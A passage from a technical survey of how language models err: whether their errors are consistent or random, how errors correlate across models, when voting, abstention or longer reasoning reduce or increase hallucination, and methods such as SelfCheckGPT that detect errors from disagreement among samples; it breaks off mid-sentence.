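Ganesh and colleagues call an error persistent if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer at least 80% of the time. They classify answers below that threshold as random, even if they are correct under the standard prompt. Most errors on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, were persistent, while far more were random on Med-HALT.

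One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B chose different treatments depending on the order of the options. The Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, even though tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy that the alternative, amoxicillin, does not. A standard benchmark counts an error that changes with the order of the options the same as one that recurs every time.

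Random errors give people conflicting answers, which can confuse them and erode their trust. They also let someone with an agenda ask repeatedly until a convenient answer appears. Persistent errors give everyone the same misinformation. Measures of uncertainty can help with random errors, and a vote across several wordings could settle some of them. The vote would not remove persistent errors, which need outside facts or better training data.

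Persistent errors can make up a large share of all errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) reports that 60% of 2,014 errors were highly consistent across altered versions of a question. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the identical wrong answer to all three versions. For paraphrases alone, the figure was 68.5%, so even rewording the question left most of these errors unchanged.

### Different models, same mistakes

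Asking several models instead of one should help if the models make different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors matched more often when two models shared a developer or a base architecture. They also matched more often when both models were accurate, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for those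 shared origins. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

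$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed rate of agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the rate expected for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would share a wrong answer on about 1.3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42.

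Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions explained little of it. Faulty answer keys may explain some of it, since accurate models will agree on the true answer when the key is wrong, and this counts as a shared error.

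Newer models share errors too. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they had the same most common answer, about twice as many as expected by chance. Each model tended to give the shared answer in a large majority of its samples. The comparison is small, and the overlap for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

Shared training text is an obvious explanation, because models trained on the same falsehood can all repeat it. To look for agreement that knowledge could not explain, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had models answer each one with A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance. The highest value of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.35. If two models used all four letters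 equally often, they would agree on about 51% of the strings at that value, compared with 25% by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for an overall preference for one letter, so these models must have responded to the individual strings in similar ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to tendencies that the models share because of how developers build and train them. The experiment shows that such tendencies exist, but it does not measure how many false answers to factual questions they cause.

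### Why estimates of the overlap differ

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a MATH question wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. By contrast, Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

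The 53% is a share of the questions that several models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama answered correctly. To count as shared in the 9.6%, an error also had to recur in all of Llama's samples.

The two measures can be far apart. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the second model is wrong on 40% of the questions where the first makes a self-consistent error. When it is wrong, it gives the first model's false answer 60% of the time, and in 40% of those cases it repeats that answer in every sample. The second model then shares only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4), even though the models agree on most of their shared mistakes.

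The tasks also differ. Two models can match by chance on a question with four options, but rarely on a free-text question. Tan and colleagues' figure comes from a single pair of models, one much larger than the other. Their result suggests that a second model will often disagree with a false answer that the first repeats every time. Results from Kim and colleagues and from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that when the second model is wrong too, it will often give the same false answer.

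### Questions that every model gets wrong

A system that picks one answer from a group of models can't be right on a question that all of them get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate, $\beta$. No vote or other selection method can have an accuracy above $1-\beta$.

Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlate, but these correlations don't determine the co-failure rate of three or more models. Suppose there are two groups of three models, and every model answers the same 100 yes/no questions. Each model gets 20 questions wrong and each pair within a group shares 10 errors, so the pairwise correlations are the same in both groups.

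| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 60 | 70 |
| One model wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two models wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three models wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Correct answers by vote | 90 | 70 |
| Highest possible score | 90 | 100 |

Group A has a co-failure rate of 10%, and Group B has a rate of zero. Group B still does worse when the models vote, because two wrong models outvote a right one on 30 questions. A low co-failure rate leaves room for improvement, but voting may not achieve it.

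Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model had attempted, a co-failure rate of 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0% and 8.1%. Software graded the answers against a key, so some of the 17 may reflect errors in the key or answers the software misread.

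A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted a rate of only 0.023. Chen explains the gap with a simple model in which a fraction $\pi$ of questions defeat everyone, and each model fails on the others independently with probability $\alpha_0$. For $m$ models,

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^m$$

If $\pi$ is 5% and $\alpha_0$ is 20%, two models both fail on 8.8% of questions and five models all fail on 5.03%. Adding more models cannot bring the rate below 5%. In Chen's data, the gap between the actual and predicted rates grew with the number of models.

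How often every model fails on the same question depends heavily on the question's format. At least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions (12.7%), though the exact count depends partly on the five language models that judged the answers. Luck explains much of the difference. If 52 models guess among four options, the chance that all of them miss is less than one in a million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model can answer, and most people don't list options when they ask a chatbot a question.

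Models can all get a question wrong without giving the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in its comparison got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%. A vote among the models would therefore return a false answer on all of these questions, with support ranging from weak to unanimous.

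### When mixing models helps

Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate than the best model alone. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less on an easier mix of tests.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This resembles Group B because the right answer was almost always available but often outvoted.

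Mixing models works better when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions. Chen compared votes among six models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated samples from the best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated samples. With three votes each, the mixed group was on average 2.7 points more accurate than the repeated samples, and it was more accurate in all 60 ways that Chen divided the samples. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

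Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee this benefit. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between these errors is $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%.

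Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests of 15 open models, using simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing models that make different errors can bring no benefit if one of them is less accurate.

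A developer can check in advance whether mixing models could help by running the candidates on questions with known answers. If the best model's accuracy is $a$, no method of choosing among the models' answers can improve on it by more than $1-\beta-a$. In Chen's MATH-500 test, the best model scored 83.6% and the limit was 94.8%, so the possible gain was at most 11.2 points. Achieving such a gain requires a way to tell which model is right. On another set of questions, where the possible gain was 4.4 points, Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing a model for each question. The best achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which could be due to chance, and two of the others did worse than always using the best single model.

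## What experiments show on factual questions

Two sets of experiments on how voting affects false answers appear to conflict. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had models answer yes or no, and voting did not consistently improve accuracy. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, let models say "I don't know", and voting lowered the hallucination rate of every model they tried it on. Much of the difference comes from questions the model is unsure about, because voting can turn these into abstentions only if the model is allowed to say "I don't know".

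### Voting when a model must answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, on four sets of yes/no questions. BoolQ contains factual questions, Com2Sense asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions. The team built the fourth set, Predict-the-Future, from events after the models' training data ended. Each model answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures.

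The team compared five ways of turning the samples into one answer: a majority vote, the answer with the highest stated confidence, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by the model's prediction of each answer's popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule explained below. They also pooled the samples of all five models, for 125 votes per question. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single sample.

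The table shows the average accuracy of a single sample at temperature 1.0, followed by the accuracy of a majority vote, in percent.

| Questions | Gemma-3-4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (100) | 61.1 → 61.0 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 69.9 → 69.9 |
| HLE (35) | 27.3 → 28.7 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 21.4 → 20.2 |
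| Predict-the-Future (100) | 52.6 → 53.8 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 51.8 → 52.1 |
| Com2Sense (100) | – | 62.5 → 38.9 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 75.6 → 77.1 |

The vote was more accurate than a single sample in eight of the 19 cases, and only two of the gains were larger than two percentage points. Both were on BoolQ, where voting raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9%. The other rules for combining answers had equally uneven results. Weighting votes by expected popularity raised Gemma's accuracy on BoolQ to 69.9% but lowered gpt-oss-20b's to 66.9%.

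With 100 questions per set, the vote's accuracy has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points. The experiment is good evidence against a large general gain, but it could easily miss a gain of two or three points.

The HLE results need careful interpretation. With only 35 questions, each one changes accuracy by almost three percentage points, and the exam's organizers had selected questions that leading models got wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so this selection favors questions on which models prefer that answer, and accuracy far below 50% is expected. The experiment confirms that voting doesn't correct the models' answers to these questions, but it can't show how often people ask similar ones. Error rates can vary widely with the choice of questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that 13.4% of unanimous votes were wrong on the medical test MedQA, compared with 79.0%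 on expert-level medical questions.

The drops of about 23 points on Com2Sense are hard to attribute to voting. Gpt-oss-20b's vote was right on 38.9% of the questions. For its single samples to be right 62.5% of the time, they would have to be right at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. Votes that close should often change from one set of 25 samples to the next, yet the leading answer on Com2Sense differed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. A difference in how the team scored single samples and votes may be a better explanation.

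On Predict-the-Future, every method scored close to 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider this their clearest negative result, since a method that could extract hidden expertise should have helped. But the methods would also score close to 50% if the models had almost no information about the outcomes to extract.

The design also excludes abstention. The prompts asked for just "yes" or "no", and the forecasting prompt told models to make their best prediction even if they weren't certain. Responses that gave neither answer did not count, so every counted answer was either right or wrong, and voting could reduce false answers only by increasing accuracy.

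### The surprisingly popular rule

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy published in 2017, is meant to find the correct answer when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted, even if it lost the vote.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but suppose 80% of people say yes. These people expect almost everyone to agree with them, and predict 95% yes. The 20% who know the answer also know that the mistake is common, and predict 80% yes. The average prediction is

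$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

Only 80% said yes, less than the predicted 92%. "No" got 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no".

The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and expect the majority to get it wrong. Repeated samples from one model don't contain such a minority, because the "yes" and "no" samples come from the same parameters and differ only by random draw. In this experiment, the predictions also came from a separate prompt for the percentage of language models that would answer "yes". For a single model, the rule compared the model's votes with its forecast for language models in general, and a gap between the two may only mean that the forecast was inaccurate. When the software found no number in a response, it entered 50%, which pushes the rule toward an ordinary majority vote.

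On BoolQ, the rule's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the majority vote's for every model. On HLE, it helped only Qwen3-235B, whose accuracy rose from 20.2% to 25.4%, a gain of about two questions. An appendix mentions large gains on HLE, but the paper's tables contain none.

Reversing the rule's recommendation gave the right answer 80% of the time on HLE. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the rule's signal favored wrong answers there. The way the questions were selected could explain this result on its own, since reversing gpt-oss-120b's plain majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. On the other question sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance, so a user would not know when to reverse it.

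### Voting when a model may abstain

Zhao and colleagues tested five models on 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, a set that reflects what people commonly want to know. They asked the models each question up to 15 times and took a majority vote. The models had to answer from memory. Another model graded each final answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and its grades differed from human graders' in only two of 300 cases checked. Abstentions did not count as false.

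Going from one sample to 15 lowered the hallucination rate of all five models. It fell by 8 points for GPT-5-mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open model. Accuracy changed little. On SimpleQA, it rose by about one point for GPT-5-mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and not at all for o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain, 4 points.

On questions where a single sample was false but the 15-sample vote was not, the vote mostly returned abstentions. The table shows the vote's results on these questions.

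| Model | SimpleQA: abstained | SimpleQA: correct | FACTS: abstained | FACTS: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.9% | 26.1% | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 20.4% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.1% | 43.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.7% | 3.3% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.6% | 7.4% | 98.6% | 1.4% |

The table leaves out questions where a correct answer or an abstention became a false answer. The overall hallucination rates include these questions and still fell.

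"I don't know" must have counted as an answer in these votes, because it often won. It also has an advantage over false answers, because all abstentions are counted together, while invented dates or names tend to differ and split the vote. Suppose a model says "I don't know" in 40% of its samples and gives each of five false dates in 12%. A single sample is false 60% of the time, but a large vote will almost always return "I don't know". If the system ignored abstentions, as some of the systems described earlier do, the vote would always return a false date. The hallucination rate from the same samples can therefore be almost 0% or 100%, depending on whether abstentions count as votes.

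The prompt also affects how readily a model abstains. Zhao and colleagues told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. GPT-5-mini refused to answer more than 80% of the questions under that instruction, so they dropped it and just asked for the answer. The model still abstained on about 37% of SimpleQA questions in a single low-effort run, so the vote still included abstentions.

### Combining samples word by word

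A vote needs short answers that match, and a biography or an encyclopedia entry offers nothing so simple to count. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, found a way to combine long answers while a model writes a new one. The model first produces several responses $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ to a prompt $x$. The software then builds $k$ new prompts, each with the original question, one of the responses, and a request to answer the question again. At each step $t$, it picks the next token that has the highest total score across all of them:

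$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(y \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, [x; r_j; x])$$

Here $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the text written so far. Every copy of the model continues from the same chosen token, so the process produces one answer. A detail that appears in only one earlier response gets little support from the other copies.

Cheng and colleagues tested integrative decoding on six open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to list five achievements of a computer scientist, and GPT-4 checked each statement against information from Wikipedia. Compared with always taking the most probable token from a single prompt, integrative decoding raised the share of true statements by 1.1 to 15.4 percentage points. Llama 3 had the largest gain, from 26.6% to 42.0%, but most of its statements were still false. Accuracy generally kept rising as the number of responses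 grew to 16, with each doubling adding a similar amount.

On LongFact, a test with much longer answers, integrative decoding raised the share of true statements by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, from levels already around 90%. The number of true facts in the answers rose more. Integrative decoding therefore did more than delete doubtful sentences, since deletion alone would have shortened the answers.

These gains are consistent with errors that vary between samples. In one example, ordinary decoding produced three false statements out of five about the computer scientist David Parnas, while integrative decoding produced none. Integrative decoding also raised scores by 3.7 to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It should not remove a false belief that shaped every earlier response, so the gain suggests that many of these models' errors on TruthfulQA were less consistent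 across samples than the test's design implies.

Simpler ways of combining long answers were less reliable. When Cheng and colleagues put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one, it tended to choose whichever came first. Asking it to merge the responses into a new one sometimes lowered accuracy, and more samples didn't consistently help.

Rewording a question can also bring out facts that a model fails to give under one wording. In *Rephrasing to Remember*, Guo, Zhao and Yoshinaga had Qwen3 models paraphrase a question and averaged the next-token probabilities across the versions. With five worked examples in the prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 36.5% to 46.0%. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 12.5%, because many of its paraphrases were meaningless or copied the examples.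 Each test used only 200 questions.

In a further test, Guo and colleagues gave each model five ready-made paraphrases of every question and counted how many led to the right answer on their own. The combined answer was right 54–67% of the time, depending on the model, when two paraphrases did, but only 4–5% of the time when none did. Combining can therefore recover a right answer that the model gives for only some wordings, but it seldom produces one when every wording fails on its own.

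### Voting with newer models

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) drew five samples for each problem and took a vote. Voting helped GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, but appeared to hurt Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%. With 20 samples, GPT-5.2 was at 86% and Opus 4.5 was still at 74.3%.

The test used 100 grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, so it is weak evidence about factual recall. The fall for Opus 4.5 is about four problems and could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.58$), while the rise for GPT-5.2 is less likely to be due to chance ($p = 0.03$). The starting scores are also strangely low, given that Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, got 93% on GSM8K with a single sample in the logs described earlier. Mehta's software cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and took the last number in a response if it found no marked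 answer, so some of the errors may have come from how the software extracted answers.

Mehta suggests that when Opus 4.5 has to produce several lines of reasoning, it overthinks and second-guesses correct answers. That explanation can't apply to voting, because the model writes each sample without seeing the others.

Other recent tests suggest that there is less for voting to correct in leading models than in small ones. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, the leading models mostly repeated their answers, while small models gave the same answer in all five samples on only 35–45% of the questions. Voting raised the small models' accuracy by 3.9 to 4.9 points, but these gains are net of many losses. In one model with 7 billion parameters, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but replaced 58 correct ones with wrong ones.

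*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra on simple tasks in mathematics, reasoning and vision. At low reasoning effort, a single attempt was right 94.9% of the time, and at least one of four attempts was right on 97.9% of the tasks. A vote over the four could therefore add at most three percentage points. At the highest effort, a single attempt was right 97.8% of the time and at least one of four was right on 97.9% of the tasks, so a vote could add at most about 0.1 points.

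These tests don't measure factual recall either. The experiments above that applied voting to factual questions used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how often the newest models repeat the same wrong answer rather than give many different ones.

### Longer reasoning

Test-time scaling also includes letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 14 models on SimpleQA, on FACTS Parametric, and on FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. They controlled the length of reasoning with an effort setting in some models and a limit on reasoning tokens in others. For open models with neither, the software added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning.

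For most models, longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. Gemini 2.5 models improved by more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The lower limit often cut them off before they finished.

False answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini, 12 for o3-mini, 9 for GPT-5 and more than 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It fell by more than 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and by 4.4 for Grok-3 mini. Most of the remaining models showed no clear trend.

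These changes mostly reflect how often a model answered rather than declined. Of the SimpleQA questions that gpt-oss-20b answered falsely at high effort but not at low effort, it had declined 95.0% at low effort and answered the other 5% correctly. Grok-3 mini improved mostly by declining to answer, which accounted for 93.1% of the false answers it avoided on SimpleQA.

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how an abstention can become a false answer. Zhao and colleagues asked the model when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI researchers. At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it considered 2008 and 2004, then wrote that he had "maybe" become a fellow in 2005. It then produced support for 2005, including an entry that his CV might contain and a list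 it claimed to recall from AAAI's website, though it had access to neither. It ended up "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a search tool, did something similar when asked for the amount of a bail bond. The correct answer was $3,000. With 256 reasoning tokens, the model ran out before reaching a conclusion and abstained. With 512, the summary of its reasoning cited CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents for a figure of $2 million.

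Repetition within one line of reasoning can look like agreement between sources. Each new mention of 2005 followed earlier mentions in the same text, so it was not an independent sample. Separate samples might have produced different years and revealed the uncertainty.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias. They also report that the model's final, false answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. Because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, the first mention probably still came after more words, with much more text following in which the model could repeat it.

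In other tests, more reasoning did not always increase hallucination. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond when they lack knowledge, reasoning models hallucinated more than models without reasoning, but giving them more reasoning did not raise the rate further. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, although many of its longer attempts exceeded the token limit, which may have affected the comparison. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in a controlled grid environment and found a hallucination rate of 4.8% both without reasoning and with the most reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, and rose more on questions about causes, from 19.7% to 27.1%.

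Reasoning can help models recall facts even when a question has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, switched reasoning on and off in three models and drew up to 100 samples per question. Reasoning raised coverage on both factual question sets, in some cases almost doubling it, so it produced correct answers that the models hardly ever gave without it.

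Part of the benefit came from computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens and then made results worse. The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers took a short list of related facts from the model's earlier reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the list back to the model. This restored most of the gain in coverage, even with reasoning off.

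The same process is risky because the model can invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check the facts in each line of reasoning, and found that reasoning with false facts was substantially more likely to end in a false answer. The AAAI example fits this finding. The false facts may not cause the false answers, though, because a hard question could lead to both.

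Zhao and colleagues also found that a small amount of reasoning had large benefits. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.1% with minimal reasoning to 41.4% at low effort, and its hallucination rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. The disappointing results came from increasing reasoning beyond low effort.

Results for late-2026 models look similar at higher effort settings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Claude Fable 5.2 got 77%, 78% and 79% of the questions right at its three highest effort settings. Its net scores (correct answers minus false ones) were 64, 65 and 67, which implies false answers to about 12–13% of all questions at each setting. On an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at one setting and 43 at the next higher one.

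Artificial Analysis publishes a different measure, the "hallucination rate", which divides false answers by all responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. For Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, this rate would be more than 50%, even though the model answered only about 12% of all questions falsely.

### What more computation cannot add

Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model has no information about a fact, no method that uses only that fixed model can supply the information. This holds even if the method queries the model any number of times, bases each query on earlier answers, and uses the probabilities the model assigns. The proof therefore covers voting, longer reasoning and having a model review its own answers.

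Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, $T_k$ the record of $k$ exchanges with it, and $\hat{R}$ the final answer. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof shows that

$$I(A;\hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A;T_k \mid c) \le I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)$$

The model's outputs depend on the truth only through what the model learned in training, so the final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model's parameters do.

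A result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the error rate $e$ satisfies

$$e \ge 1 - \frac{\log 2 + I(A;\hat{p} \mid c)}{\log m}$$

If the model has no information about a birthday, $m$ is 365 and the mutual information is zero. The bound is then $1 - \log 2/\log 365$, or about 0.88, so any method must be wrong at least 88% of the time.

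The true minimum error rate is higher, at 99.7%, because a random guess is right one time in 365. The bound is loose because the proof uses $\log 2$ for the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. That uncertainty reaches $\log 2$ only when the chance of being right is 50%, and it is close to zero when the answer is almost certainly wrong. The proof also counts all 365 dates as possible after an error, although an error rules out the date that was guessed. Keeping both terms exact gives 364/365.

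The bound counts an abstention as an error, so it limits accuracy but doesn't by itself force a model to hallucinate. A model that always says "I don't know" satisfies it without making a false statement. If a model answers a share $a$ of such questions, the bound implies a hallucination rate of at least $a - 0.12$, and the actual rate is about $0.997a$. Longer reasoning that leads a model to answer more of these questions will therefore produce more false answers.

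*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a related limit from a model's finite memory for facts. A model that abstains on some questions can use its memory for the others. The limit is weaker when many answers follow from one stored fact, because the model then has fewer independent facts to remember.

The assumption that a model has no information about the answer seldom holds for real questions. The model in the bridge example gave the correct year in 28% of its samples, so it had some information, but this was lost in the vote. More computation can help in such cases, as it did when Gekhman and colleagues switched reasoning on. A model can also get new information from outside. When GPT-5-mini had a search tool, longer reasoning lowered its hallucination rate.

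### How both results can hold

A small invented example can reproduce both of the main findings with the same model. Suppose it faces 100 questions of three kinds:

- On 35 questions it knows the answer, which it gives in 80% of its samples. It abstains in 10% and gives scattered false answers in the other 10%.
- On 45 questions it doesn't know the answer. It abstains in 40% of its samples and spreads the other 60% over many false answers, each less common than "I don't know".
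- On 20 questions it has a misconception. It gives the same false answer in 60% of its samples, the correct answer in 30%, and abstains in 10%.

The table compares a single sample with a vote over many samples, first when the model may abstain and then when it must answer. The forced-answer figures assume that forcing an answer increases the share of each true or false answer by the same factor.

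| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| May abstain, single sample | 34 | 42.5 | 23.5 |
| May abstain, vote | 35 | 20 | 45 |
| Must answer, single sample | 37.8 | 62.2 | 0 |
| Must answer, vote | 35 | 65 | 0 |

If the model may abstain, voting cuts the number of false answers by more than half and adds one correct answer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a smaller reduction. If the model must answer, voting slightly lowers accuracy and produces slightly more false answers. This is close to the result of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who observed no benefit. Adding more questions on which the model has a misconception, as the selection of HLE did, would make voting look worse in both cases.

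The difference comes from the 45 questions whose answers the model doesn't know. If abstaining is allowed, voting turns the scattered false answers to these questions into abstentions. In the experiments, longer reasoning often had the opposite effect, because it led models to pick one possible answer and defend it. Neither method changed accuracy much, since the models had little information about these facts to recover.

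On the 20 questions with a misconception, voting produces more false answers under either design. A single sample that may abstain gives 12 false answers on average, while the vote gives 20, each supported by about 60% of the samples. The improvement in the overall hallucination rate hides this increase, and people who read only the voted answers would see these falsehoods more often than before.

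## Using disagreement among samples to detect errors and abstain

A vote on the bridge question returns only 1928 and hides the fact that the 25 samples contained four different years, which is a reason to doubt all of them. A system can instead treat this disagreement as a warning and abstain, search for evidence or ask a person. This works well when a model's errors vary from sample to sample, but badly when the model repeats the same error.

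### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested the idea on 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. GPT-3 wrote each passage at temperature 0, then wrote 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the most accurate version of the method, a language model reads each sentence of the original passage and decides whether each of the 20 others supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence $i$ is the average over the $N$ samples:

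$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence about where someone was born, it scores 0.75.

Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. Flagging those with the highest scores was right about 93% of the time, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 88%.

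A typical passage had eight sentences, so 20 samples required 160 checks. With four samples, the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76, almost as high as the 0.78 with 20. Checking against the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the correlation to 0.86.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, applies the same idea to short answers. The software samples ten answers at temperature 1 and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. The software then computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$:

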